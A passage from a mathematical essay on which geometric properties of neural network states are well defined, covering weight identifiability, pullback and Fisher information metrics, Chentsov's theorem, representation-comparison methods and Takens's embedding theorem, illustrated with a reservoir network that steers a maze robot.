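for all v₁ and v₂. Differentiating with respect to each variable shows that tanh would need the same slope at v₁ as at v₂ for every pair, so it would have to be a straight line. Each new unit must therefore be a multiple of one old unit, and tanh(tv) = t tanh v leaves only t = 1 and t = −1. The only possible changes are to renumber the neurons and flip their signs.

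*For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proved a much stronger result for networks in continuous time. Generically, if two tanh networks start at zero and give the same output for every possible input over time, they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to renumbering and sign flips. The paper's argument for a single neuron shows why. If c tanh(bu) = c′ tanh(b′u) for every input u, then comparing the first two terms of the series tanh v = v − v³/3 + … gives cb = c′b′ and cb³ = c′b′³. If cb is not zero, then b² = b′², so the two neurons differ at most in sign.

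Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, gave a version for networks that move in steps:

x(n+1) = Dx(n) + tanh(Ax(n) + Bu(n))

y(n) = Cx(n)

where D is a diagonal matrix, so each neuron may keep part of its own old activity. Besides some requirements on the activation function that tanh meets, the theorem needs these conditions:

- Every neuron receives at least one input directly.
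- No two neurons have the same input weights, or the same weights with opposite signs.
- Every neuron has a nonzero weight to at least one output.
- The inputs can drive the linear system with matrices A + D and B to any state.

The response to the first input, C tanh(Bu), already determines B and C up to renumbering and sign flips, because tanh functions with different input weights are linearly independent. Very large inputs then saturate tanh, which isolates the effect of D, and the later responses determine A. The conditions are generic, meaning they fail only for weights that satisfy certain polynomial equations, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost never satisfy them.

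Albertini and Sontag show in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* that, for starting states other than zero, the weights and the starting state are unique in the same sense if the network is observable. This result covers networks without the D term whose input weights meet the first two conditions above. Observability is also necessary, because if two starting states always produce the same outputs, no experiment can tell which one the network started from. A network is not observable if some of its units have no chain of connections leading to an output, and removing those units does not change the network's behaviour.

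Feedforward networks, which have no recurrent connections, have a similar property. Fefferman and Markel (1993) show in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* that, apart from technicalities, the outputs of a tanh network with any number of layers, taken over all inputs, determine its architecture, weights and thresholds.

A network of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ × n! combinations of renumbering and sign flips. That is 8 for two neurons and about 10⁴²²⁰ for the 1,400 units of the maze reservoir. Each of these changes preserves all distances and angles. If we allow no other coordinate changes, nearest neighbours, right angles and flat boundaries all become properties of the network.

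### Does the theorem cover the maze network?

The reservoir's update rule has the form that the discrete-time theorem requires. If we divide every activity by the leak rate α, we get D = (1 − α)I, A = αW and B = Wᵢₙ. But Chaix-Eichel and colleagues set the input connectivity to 0.2, so each unit has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of having no connection to any of the eight sensors. About 235 of the 1,400 units would then have no sensor input, which violates the theorem's first two conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so the weights may still be unique, although the theorem doesn't prove it.

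The theorem also assumes that we know the network's full behaviour, meaning its response to every possible sequence of inputs, including sensor readings that no maze could produce. Many different random reservoirs could probably steer the robot round the figure 8, so its behaviour in the maze would hardly constrain their weights.

Even if we accept the neurons as axes, we still have to decide what to plot along them. Suppose three states give a unit total inputs of 0, 1 and 3, and the unit applies tanh to produce outputs of 0, 0.76 and 0.995. The middle state is nearer to the lowest one if we measure inputs but nearer to the highest one if we measure outputs, the same reversal we saw with the logarithm. Both quantities belong to the same unit, and nothing about the unit makes either one the correct measure of distance.

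### What readouts and noise add

The coordinate changes that remain also depend on the type of unit. For networks of ReLU units, *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) notes that we can multiply a unit's outgoing weights by any positive number if we divide its incoming weights by the same number. This rescales the unit's activity without changing the network's output. So even if the neurons' axes are special, the unit of length along each one is arbitrary. Stretching one axis can change a state's nearest neighbour, as it did for L₁ in the toy network, so we cannot determine from a ReLU network's behaviour which states are neighbours.

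The network's linear readout may also be a reason to prefer some coordinates. The maze robot steers by a weighted sum, and states that produce the same sum lie on a plane in the original coordinates but usually on a curved surface after a nonlinear change of coordinates. This is a good reason to care about linear decodability, but not to prefer one set of angles or distances, because every invertible linear map turns one weighted sum into another.

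The readout may also depend little on the directions that stand out in a plot. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues trained networks to produce a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation depending on a cue. When the output weights started small, the two leading principal components were enough to reconstruct the output, with an R² of 0.99. When the weights started large, the two leading components gave an R² of only 0.005, and a good reconstruction needed eight. In these "oblique" networks, activity along the two leading components rotated the same way for both cues, so a researcher who looked only at those components would have missed the difference between clockwise and anticlockwise. The PCA plot of the maze network separates the two sides, but that does not show that the robot steers by those components.

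Whether a network counts as aligned or oblique depends on the scale used for each neuron. Suppose two uncorrelated activities x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the output is x₂. The leading component is x₁, which has no effect on the output, so the network counts as oblique. If we rescale x₂ to y₂ = 100x₂, the leading component becomes y₂, the readout weight shrinks to 0.01, and the network counts as aligned even though its output is the same.

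Noise can make these scales meaningful. Schuessler and colleagues added noise to the activity during training and found that oblique networks develop a feedback loop that suppresses noise in the output. The size of the output fluctuations does not depend on the coordinates used for the state. Independent noise of equal strength in every neuron, as in the working-memory networks of Cueva and colleagues, gives a reason to prefer one way of measuring angles and provides a unit of length, the standard deviation of the noise. Independent noise can also reveal the neurons' axes if it is not Gaussian, as with the variability of spike counts. Rotations do not change the distribution of equal-strength Gaussian noise, so it does not single out those axes.

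| What we require the new description to keep | Linear changes that remain |
|---|---|
| Linear units and a linear readout | all invertible maps |
| Equal, independent Gaussian noise in every neuron | rotations and reflections |
| ReLU units | renumbering, positive rescaling of each neuron |
| tanh units | renumbering, sign flips |

### Evidence for shared axes

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that some axes are privileged in both brains and artificial networks. They object that many popular methods of analysis ignore the tuning of individual neurons. If the axes of a network's neurons were arbitrary, its neurons would match those of another network trained on similar data no better than random mixtures of neurons would.

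Some brain areas respond selectively to faces, places or food, perhaps because these things matter to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also contain neurons selective for particular categories, even though the categories have no such importance to them. It proposes that the axes defined by these neurons help performance under structural constraints, such as nonlinear activation functions, which make some directions different from others. To test this, the study trained image classifiers with an extra term that pushed their axes towards or away from those of a reference network. If pushing the axes away reduced accuracy, the shared axes would be more than a by-product of training.

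Shared axes would make single-neuron tuning worth studying and would count against any method that discards it. But they would be evidence of which solutions networks tend to find. Two networks may develop the same axes because those axes are easy to learn or need little wiring, and a network with different axes could still produce the same outputs.

### Facts about the implementation

Albertini and Sontag's result depends on comparing tanh networks only with other tanh networks. They remark that, under suitable assumptions of controllability and observability, the general theory of nonlinear systems would give the weaker conclusion that some abstract diffeomorphism connects two networks with the same behaviour. In general, then, behaviour fixes the state space only up to a smooth change of coordinates. The further requirement that the system consist of tanh units fixes the neurons' axes.

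We can drop that requirement without affecting the robot. Suppose a programmer replaces the reservoir with software that stores y = Tx, where T is a rotation that mixes all 1,400 activities. At each step the program calculates the reservoir's next state in rotated form and gives the same steering command. After the same history, the two controllers respond identically to every input, and the map between their states is smooth. If representing left and right depended on the neurons' axes, the reservoir might represent them while the program did not. Anyone who accepts this has to explain what the program lacks, since it makes all the same turns.

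The axes are still objective. If an experimenter silences unit 7 of the reservoir, one activity becomes zero, and how the robot then steers does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Erasing the seventh number in the program disturbs a mixture of all the units and may have a completely different effect. The two controllers may also differ in energy use and in how they respond to noise in their components. Neuroscientists have good reasons to study such differences, especially to predict the effects of an injury or a drug.

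If the reservoir has a left-turn cell, we know what that component does and what removing it might disrupt. The rotated program may have no such cell. But in both controllers, the states before left turns are separate from those before right turns, and they lead to the same difference in steering.

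## Distances defined by the network: pullback and Fisher information metrics

If we measure the distance between two states by how differently they make the robot steer, the reservoir and its rotated copy give the same distances, although they use different axes. Measuring distance this way requires a method for carrying distances from the space of steering outputs back to the space of states.

A metric gives the length of every small step in a space. It consists of a matrix M(y) at each point y, and a small step dy from that point has the squared length

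dyᵀ M(y) dy

The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. If M is the identity matrix everywhere, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance.

Suppose that a smooth map f takes each point x of one space to a point y = f(x) of another, and that only the second space has a metric. A small step dx becomes dy = J dx, where J is the Jacobian of f. We can give dx the length of its image:

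dyᵀM dy = (J dx)ᵀM(J dx) = dxᵀ(JᵀMJ)dx

The matrix G = JᵀMJ is the pullback metric on the first space. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2014) note in *Two-Stage Metric Learning* that G is in general only positive semi-definite. It never gives a step a negative squared length, but it gives zero length to any step that does not change the output of f.

In the two-neuron toy network, the output is o = x₁ − x₂, so J = (1, −1). With M = 1, a small step has squared length (dx₁ − dx₂)². The outputs at L₁, L₂ and R are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.4, so L₁ is 0.5 from L₂ and 0.8 from R. Doubling the second activity made R the nearest neighbour of L₁ in Euclidean distance, but under the pullback metric the doubling changes J to (1, −0.5) and leaves both distances unchanged.

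### Embedding metrics and output metrics

Researchers pull metrics back through two maps, one from task variables to neural states and one from states to outputs. An embedding metric is Euclidean distance in state space pulled back to the task variables, such as the angle of a stimulus. It measures how far the state moves when a task variable changes slightly. An output metric is a distance between outputs pulled back to the states, and it measures how far the output moves when the state changes slightly.

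For an embedding metric, let x = e(p) be the state that the task variables p produce, and let J be the Jacobian of e. Then G = JᵀJ. Another researcher might describe the same task by variables q, with p = k(q). If K is the Jacobian of k, then J becomes JK and G becomes KᵀGK. The same small change in the task is now dq = K⁻¹dp, and its squared length is

dqᵀKᵀGK dq = dpᵀG dp

Lengths therefore don't depend on whether we measure an angle in degrees or radians, or a loudness on a logarithmic scale.

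The pullback metric depends on the coordinates of state space. If J is the Jacobian of the network's map into state space, Euclidean distance in the original coordinates x gives the metric JᵀJ. In new coordinates y = h(x), Euclidean distance gives JᵀHᵀHJ, where H is the Jacobian of h. The two metrics agree for every network only if HᵀH = I, which limits h to rotations, reflections and shifts.

An output metric survives every diffeomorphism of state space. Let J now be the Jacobian of the map r from states to outputs. In the new coordinates this map is r(h⁻¹(y)), its Jacobian is JH⁻¹, and the metric becomes H⁻ᵀGH⁻¹. The step dx becomes H dx, and its squared length is

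(H dx)ᵀ(H⁻ᵀGH⁻¹)(H dx) = dxᵀG dx

The map h preserves the length of every small step, and therefore of every path. It also matches the paths between two states with the paths between their images, so the shortest path between the two states has the same length as the shortest path between their images.

Transforming the Euclidean formula along with the states also preserves its lengths, but two researchers who began with different coordinates would have to agree on whose coordinates the original formula applies to. An output metric requires no such agreement, because both researchers can get the same lengths by putting the network into each state and observing its output.

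The disadvantage of an output metric is that it ignores most directions in state space. The maze network has 1,400 units but only one output, so at each state the metric gives length to only one direction. The distance between two states also depends on which paths are allowed. If any path through state space is allowed, two states with the same steering command are often at distance zero, because a path of constant output joins them. If the path must follow the loop of states that the network visits, it passes through other steering commands and has a positive length.

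### Networks that stretch some inputs and compress others

Pellegrino and Chadwick introduce their use of the embedding metric with a network of three tanh units. Its input is a point on a circle, and it has to output 1 for one half of the circle and −1 for the other. After training, the hidden state moved furthest per degree of change in the input near the two boundaries between the halves, which did not happen in an untrained network.

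As with nearest neighbours, the result depends on whether we measure a unit's output or its total input. For example, if a unit's activity is tanh(3 sin θ) and the boundary is at θ = 0, its activity changes by 3 per radian at the boundary and by 0.12 per radian at 45°, so the boundary looks stretched by a factor of 25 relative to 45°. The unit's total input, 3 sin θ, changes by 3 and 2.12 per radian at these angles, so the factor is only 1.4.

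In a recurrent network, the time since the start of a trial acts as another task variable. Let m numbers κ specify the input, as in the theorem that limits intrinsic dimension to m + 1, and let the network follow

dx/dt = Wφ(x) − x + Bu(t)

where φ is the activation function. Write f for the velocity dx/dt and A for the matrix of derivatives of the state with respect to κ. The Jacobian then has f as its first column and A as the rest, so JᵀJ contains |f|² for steps in time, AᵀA for changes of input, and fᵀA for combinations of the two. Differentiating the network's equation with respect to κ gives

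dA/dt = (Wφ′(x) − I)A + B du/dκ

with A = 0 at the start, because all trials begin in the same state.

A network with one linear unit and a constant input κ illustrates these terms. It follows dx/dt = −x + κ. Starting from x = 0, this gives x = κ(1 − e⁻ᵗ). The time term, κ²e⁻²ᵗ, falls from κ² to 0, while the input term, (1 − e⁻ᵗ)², rises from 0 to 1. The state therefore changes only with time at first, and eventually only with the input. Pellegrino and Chadwick found the same pattern in a three-unit network that settles on a line of fixed points.

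They then trained a network on a contextual decision task. The network received two noisy inputs, with average values between −0.2 and 0.2, and a signal indicating which one was relevant. At the end of the trial, it had to output the sign of the relevant input. Early in the trial, the metric gave roughly equal lengths to changes in either input and in time. Near the end, the time term was close to zero, the term for the irrelevant input had shrunk considerably, and the metric stretched the relevant direction near the decision boundary.

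The compression depends less on the coordinates than the stretching does. If a change in the irrelevant input leaves the state exactly where it was, it does so in every coordinate system. This is only approximately true for near-zero lengths, but a relabelling that multiplies all small lengths by factors between a and b can change the ratio of two lengths by at most a factor of b/a. The stretching is finite, so a suitable smooth relabelling can even it out. Pellegrino and Chadwick also found that, late in the trial, the network's output changed a lot with the relevant input and hardly at all with the irrelevant one. This comparison involves only inputs and outputs, so the choice of state coordinates can't affect it.

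Another task, similar to the working-memory task of Cueva and colleagues, required the network to output the two angles one at a time after the delay. The state again lay on a torus during the delay. The network could report one angle at a time in two simple ways. It could rotate the torus without changing its shape, so that each angle lined up with the readout in turn, or it could shrink the torus along the angle it was not about to report. The metric changed little during the delay. During the report, the torus shrank along the angle not being reported and its alignment with the readout also changed, so the network used both methods.

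Pellegrino and Chadwick also found that the torus was not flat, with positive curvature in some places and negative in others. Any torus that isn't flat must have both, because its total curvature is zero by the Gauss–Bonnet theorem. The networks of Cueva and colleagues produced something close to a Clifford torus, which is flat. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the results don't contradict each other. The curvature comes from the embedding metric, so a smooth relabelling of the states could change it.

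Embedding and output metrics can differ in which inputs they show a network separating. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks to treat each of two angles as true or false, depending on which half of the circle it lay in, and then to apply a logical operation such as AND. The hidden layer's embedding metric was stretched wherever either angle crossed from one half to the other. The metric pulled back from the output layer to the inputs was stretched near the boundaries where the correct answer changes. In the AND task, if the second angle is false, the first can cross its boundary without changing the correct answer, but the hidden layer still separates the inputs on either side of the crossing.

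For a linear network on the AND task, Brandon and colleagues derived the part of the hidden layer's metric that comes from training. We can write the squared length of a small step as

½a²(cos θ₁ dθ₁ + cos θ₂ dθ₂)²

where a grows during training. The bracket is the change in sin θ₁ + sin θ₂, so only that sum matters. They describe the metric as close to degenerate at some points, but this part of it gives zero length to at least one direction at every point.

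Networks of 100 hidden units learned to report whether exactly one of the angles is true (the XOR task), but their solutions depended on their initial weights. Networks that started with small weights (the rich regime) learned to ignore the irrelevant parts of the input and gave correct answers on a region of the torus held out of training. Networks that started with large weights (the lazy regime) stayed close to their random starting point and failed on that region.

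### Comparing the metrics of two networks

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, turned embedding metrics into a distance between networks, which they call metric similarity analysis (MSA). At each input, two networks have metrics G and G′. For every direction in which the task variables can change, we divide the squared length under G by the squared length under G′. If λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest of these ratios, the distance at that input is

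d = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

MSA averages d over all inputs. If one network's lengths are a fixed multiple of the other's in every direction, d is 0. Reparametrising the task or rotating either state space leaves both squared lengths unchanged, so their ratios stay the same.

Rescaling a neuron changes the MSA distance. Suppose a network stores two task variables in two neurons, as (u₁, u₂). If we double the second activity, the ratios of the original pullback metric to the new one are 1 and 1/4 along the two variables, and MSA gives a distance of 0.5 between the network and the same network with one activity expressed in different units.

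MSA also cannot detect stretching that is equal in all directions at each input. With a single task variable there is only one direction, so λ_max = λ_min and the distance between any two networks is 0. MSA therefore could not detect the stretching that Pellegrino and Chadwick found in their three-unit network, and it would give a distance of 0 between any two maze networks if we described each circuit only by its phase.

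Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared rich and lazy networks that classified points in a square. The two kinds were almost identical under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible. Under MSA, a rich and a lazy network were much less similar than two networks of the same kind with different random starts. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also compared recurrent networks with state-space models, which pass linear dynamics through a nonlinear function, on the working-memory task. The metric of the torus stayed nearly the same throughout the delay in the recurrent network but changed in the state-space model.

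With time added as a task variable, MSA can compare geometry and dynamics together. It grouped networks by design and by whether they had been trained, whereas under DSA, untrained recurrent networks were the most similar to trained state-space models. This result favors MSA only if networks with the same design and training work alike, which the experiment assumes. Conjugate networks can have different metrics, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge, so a large MSA distance does not show that two networks have different dynamics.

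### The Fisher information metric

Defining an output metric requires a distance between outputs. If the outputs are probabilities, the usual choice is the Fisher information metric, which measures a small step by how distinguishable the output distributions are before and after the step.

Suppose that a noisy version of the robot turns left at the next fork with probability p. If we could observe n independent turns from the same state, the share of left turns would have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). A small change dp is therefore √n · dp/√(p(1−p)) standard deviations in size. Without the factor √n, this is the Fisher length ds:

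ds² = dp²/p + dp²/(1−p) = dp² / (p(1−p))

Many classifiers compute the log-odds z = ln(p/(1−p)) instead of p. Since dp = p(1−p)dz, the metric in terms of z is

ds² = p(1−p)dz²

Integrating this gives the distance between any two probabilities p₁ and p₂. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) gives the formula for n repeated choices, which for a single choice is 2|arcsin√p₁ − arcsin√p₂|.

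| Change in p | Change in log-odds | Fisher length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.927 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.40 | 0.443 |

The second change is larger in log-odds but less than half as long in the Fisher metric, because a robot that turns left 90% of the time is fairly hard to distinguish from one that does so 99% of the time. The range from always turning right to always turning left has length π in the Fisher metric, although it is infinite in log-odds.

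If the log-odds are a weighted sum wᵀx, pulling this metric back to the states gives G = p(1−p)wwᵀ. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) give the general form for outputs with more than two options, G = JᵀΣJ, in *The Geometric Wall*. Here J is the Jacobian of the scores that a language model turns into probabilities π for the next token, and Σ = diag(π) − ππᵀ. They point out that two states can be close in Euclidean distance and far apart under G, or the reverse, but they use the metric only as motivation and never compute it. *FishBack* (2026) applies the same formula to interventions in a language model's earlier layers, where the final layer's Fisher matrix is the wrong metric unless it is first pulled back through the layers in between.

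The embedding metric JᵀJ depends on the coordinates used for neural activity, but the Fisher metric can remove this dependence by measuring distance relative to the noise. If each neuron has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the Fisher metric on the task variables is JᵀJ/σ². Changing the activity coordinates also transforms the noise, so nearby values of the task variables remain exactly as easy to distinguish from the noisy activity. This holds as long as we measure the noise instead of assuming that it is Gaussian with equal variance in whichever coordinates we use.

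*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) uses this metric to explain why networks stretch space near category boundaries. In wide networks with weak noise trained to categorize stimuli, optimal learning makes the Fisher information in the neural activity follow the categorical Fisher information, which measures how fast the category probabilities change from one stimulus to the next. These probabilities change quickly near a boundary, so more of the network's state space should represent that region. Brandon and colleagues found a related effect when they added noise to the input angles during training. Their networks' outputs changed more gradually across the boundary, and the stretching there decreased.

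The categorical Fisher information can peak away from the category boundary. For two categories and a single feature s, it equals p(1−p)(dz/ds)², where p is the probability of one category given s and z is its log-odds. The factor p(1−p) is largest at the boundary, where p = 1/2, but if z is getting steeper there, the product peaks on the steeper side. For two Gaussian categories with the same variance, z is linear in s, so the peak is at the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the shift is typically small in other cases.

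### Chentsov's theorem

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) emphasises that every metric preserves lengths under a smooth change of parameters if we transform it properly. This property therefore does not single out the Fisher metric. The reason to prefer the Fisher metric is a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov, which requires the metric to be unaffected by a different kind of change.

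Suppose we toss a fair coin after every left turn and record "left with heads" or "left with tails" instead of "left". The coin toss carries no information about the robot, so the distance between two probability distributions should not change. The Fisher distance stays the same because the term dp²/p becomes two terms of (dp/2)²/(p/2), which add up to dp²/p. The Euclidean distance shrinks because dp² becomes two terms of (dp/2)², which add up to dp²/2.

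Chentsov's theorem says that, apart from a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric with this property. It assumes a finite number of outcomes, all with positive probability, and a smooth metric for each number of outcomes from two upwards. The lengths must stay the same whenever we renumber the outcomes or split them in fixed proportions that carry no information. (The technical term for these operations is congruent Markov embeddings.)

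The proof is short. Write vₐ for the change in the probability of outcome a.

1. If all N outcomes are equally likely, renumbering them makes no difference, so the squared length must be c_N Σvₐ² for some constant c_N.
2. Splitting every outcome into k equal parts turns each vₐ into k changes of vₐ/k. The squared length becomes c_kN Σvₐ²/k, which must equal c_N Σvₐ². So c_kN = k c_N for all k and N, which is possible only if c_N = cN for a single constant c.
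3. If the probabilities are fractions pₐ = kₐ/N, we can split outcome a into kₐ equal parts and get N equally likely outcomes. The squared length is cN Σvₐ²/kₐ = c Σvₐ²/pₐ, which is the Fisher metric.
4. Such fractions come as close as we like to any other probabilities, so by continuity the formula holds for those as well.

Other versions of the theorem use different assumptions. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) requires that random processing of the outcomes never increases a length, since such processing cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish. The theorem for finitely many outcomes doesn't directly cover a steering angle, which has infinitely many possible values. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) discusses attempts to extend the theorem to such cases, and *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) proves a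 version for families that include the Gaussian distributions. This version replaces the requirement about splitting outcomes with two others, one about repeated independent observations and one about summaries that lose no information about the distribution.

The theorem applies only after we have chosen the outcomes, and the lengths do not depend on how much the difference between two outcomes matters. If the outcomes are "left", "right" and "crash", exchanging any two of them leaves all lengths unchanged.

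### Distances that equivalent models share

Syrota and colleagues apply the same idea to generative models in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025). Such a model produces data, such as images, from a few hidden numbers called latent variables. Two models that produce exactly the same distribution of data can arrange these variables differently, so the Euclidean distance between the latent variables of two images depends partly on chance in training. The paper shows that latent distances defined by the network are identifiable in a large class of models, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them. Researchers can compute these distances from a trained model without changing how they train it.

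We can see why by treating the data as the output. Suppose two models, f and g, produce the same set of images, and each image comes from only one setting of the latent variables in each model. If both maps and their inverses are smooth, g⁻¹(f(z)) is a diffeomorphism from f's latent variables to g's. A metric on images pulls back to both sets of variables, and by the proof for output metrics, paths matched by this diffeomorphism have the same length. The identifiable distances are therefore those measured through the data. They still depend on how we measure the difference between two images, and using Euclidean distance is as much a choice for pixel values as it is for neural activities.

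### Comparing distances in activations and in behaviour

The choice between a network's embedding metric and its output metric would matter less if the two agreed. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether they do in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then took the square roots of the model's output probabilities and fitted a second curve to those. A small change in the square roots has squared length Σ(d√pₐ)² = ¼Σdpₐ²/pₐ, so lengths along this curve are proportional to Fisher lengths.

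They measured the distance between each pair of answers along both curves and in a straight line through activation space. They repeated this with months, letters and ages. They also used arbitrary words that followed a random walk on a grid or a cylinder, and for these they fitted surfaces instead of curves. The values in the table are correlations with distance along the output curve or surface. The last row comes from a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley.

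| Task | Along the activation curve or surface | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the activations and the outputs have approximately the same geometry up to scale. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Letters and ages lie on open curves in both the activations and the outputs. If the two curves pass through the answers in the same order at roughly even spacing, the distance between two answers along either curve is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, so the correlation is close to 1 regardless of what else the network does. The weekday correlation is based on only 21 pairs of days.

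The correlation of 0.99 in the car result has a further problem, because it compares the activations with a function of themselves. The states come from the part of the model that encodes each frame. The "output" is a set of probabilities for the car's position, which the researchers calculated from the distances between those same states and the average state for each position. The straight-line value of 0.06 is still informative. The curve bends back so far that the states for the left wall and the goal are close together, although they belong to opposite ends of the valley.

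Their interventions are better evidence. They replaced the language model's activation with points along either the fitted curve or the straight line from one answer to another. Along the curve, probability moved gradually through the days in between, whereas along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The straight-line outputs were also on average 2.8 times as far from those the model normally produces. The outputs don't depend on the state coordinates, but what counts as a straight line does. In coordinates that unrolled the curve, the "straight" path could have followed it. The experiment shows that straight lines between activations are a poor guide to the states the model uses.

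Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations whose outputs would follow the output curve. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The output metric alone can't determine such a path. The weekday outputs are eight probabilities that add up to 1, so they can vary in only seven directions. The search covered 32 directions, so at least 25 have no first-order effect on these outputs. In their theoretical account, Wurgaft and colleagues add a small multiple of the Euclidean metric to give those directions a length, which brings back the dependence on coordinates.

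### Noise, inputs and the time horizon

A researcher who uses an output metric no longer has to choose coordinates for the states but still has to decide what counts as an output and how to measure it.

The noise model is part of this decision. If the toy network's output is a steering angle with Gaussian noise of constant size, Fisher length is proportional to the change in o, and L₁ is 1.6 times as far from R as from L₂. If the output instead sets the log-odds of a left turn, with z = 5o, the Fisher distance from L₁ is 0.50 to L₂ and 1.73 to R, which is 3.5 times as far. A rule that kept the probability near 1/2 until o exceeded 0.4 would put R closer to L₁ than L₂ is. If the robot's steering has no noise, the Fisher metric is undefined, because a single observation distinguishes any two different outputs.

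A more serious problem is that a one-step output metric assigns zero distance between states that differ only in a memory that does not yet affect the output. While the maze robot drives along the corridor, its steering is probably almost the same before a left turn as before a right turn. A metric based on the next steering command would then put the two groups of states almost no distance apart, although the difference between them determines which way the robot will turn. Wurgaft and colleagues also consider only the next token for simplicity, and they list whole sequences as future work.

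We can include later outputs. For a fixed sequence of inputs, let J_k be the Jacobian of the output k steps from now with respect to the present state. If the noise is independent at each step, squared lengths add up, and the metric for the next T outputs is

G_T = J₀ᵀMJ₀ + J₁ᵀMJ₁ + … + J_(T−1)ᵀMJ_(T−1)

The proof that lengths survive relabelling still applies, because the T outputs together are simply a longer output.

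Suppose a network stores a number m that stays constant and outputs cm, where the input c is 0 in the corridor and 1 for five steps at the fork. If the robot has 50 steps of corridor left, a change dm has length zero for every T up to 50. With M = 1, the length is |dm| for T = 51 and √5|dm| for T = 55. If the inputs never include a fork, the length is zero for every T. The metric therefore depends on the inputs we choose as well as on T.

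For the robot, we also have to decide whether to feed both states the same sensor readings or let each state steer, which changes the readings that follow. If each state steers, a robot about to turn left and one about to turn right will keep taking opposite sides on every lap. The squared distance between their steering commands then grows roughly in proportion to T, so we have to stop at some T, average over time, or give later steps less weight.

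The next fork is a natural place to stop. If the output is the next turn and p is the probability that it is a left, the change from p = 0.99 to p = 0.999 has a length of 0.14, while the change from 0.99 to 0.01 has a length of 2.74. In a robot with only a little noise, this distance groups the corridor states by the coming turn and almost ignores how far along the corridor the robot is. It does so because the researcher chose "left" and "right" as the outcomes. Using the steering angles up to the end of the next turn as the output would also separate the two groups, without anyone naming them, but the distance would then also depend on the robot's position in the corridor.

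## What an observer who sees only part of the network can recover

With an output metric, a researcher can put the network into any state and watch what it does next. Someone who records from an animal's brain usually can't do this. They see only what they chose to measure, and even a quantity that survives every relabelling of the record may be wrong for the network. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, list common limits of recordings. Researchers see few conditions, a small share of the neurons and only some of their inputs. Calcium imaging also smooths the signal over time. For the maze robot, an observer's choices could have these effects:

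| Choice | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | only units that respond alike on both sides | the two passes through the corridor coincide |
| Inputs | only the "left" cue | the right-hand lap never occurs |
| Time window | 300 of the 700 steps in a circuit | the loop looks like an open curve |
| Smoothing | averages over a full circuit | every moment gets the same value |
| Projection | the first two principal components | separate strands may cross |

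A measurement is a change of coordinates only if it gives different states different values. Recording two neurons whose joint activity crosses itself like a figure 8, when a third neuron would separate the strands, fails this test. One such curve is

(sin t, sin 2t, cos t)

as t runs from 0 to 2π. The first two activities are both 0 at t = 0 and again at t = π, so an observer without the third neuron finds two loops instead of one.

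Routine data cleaning can cause such losses. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) leaves out the electrodes at stimulated sites in human brain recordings because the stimulation saturates them. It notes that leaving them out can merge states that the full set of electrodes would separate.

The observer of the figure 8 can still tell the strands apart by taking a second reading a moment later. The first neuron's activity is positive just after t = 0 and negative just after t = π, so the second reading provides the information that the missing neuron would have given.

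### Takens's theorem

Takens (1981), in *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence*, proved that this works very generally. Suppose the states of a system form a compact (closed and bounded) manifold of dimension d, and the update rule φ is smooth with a smooth inverse. An observer records one number h(x) at each step and lists 2d + 1 successive values:

H(x) = ( h(x), h(φ(x)), …, h(φ²ᵈ(x)) )

For generic φ and h, the map H is an embedding, meaning it is smooth, sends different states to different lists and has a smooth inverse on the set of lists it produces. Robinson (2005) states the theorem with "generic" as a condition on the pair (φ, h). For a given φ, H is an embedding if the system has finitely many periodic orbits, each with distinct eigenvalues, and h is generic.

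The number 2d + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of states has 2d degrees of freedom, and requiring the two states to agree on a reading normally removes one. With 2d + 1 readings, there are normally no two distinct states that agree on all of them. With two readings of a curve, isolated crossings can remain, as in the figure 8.

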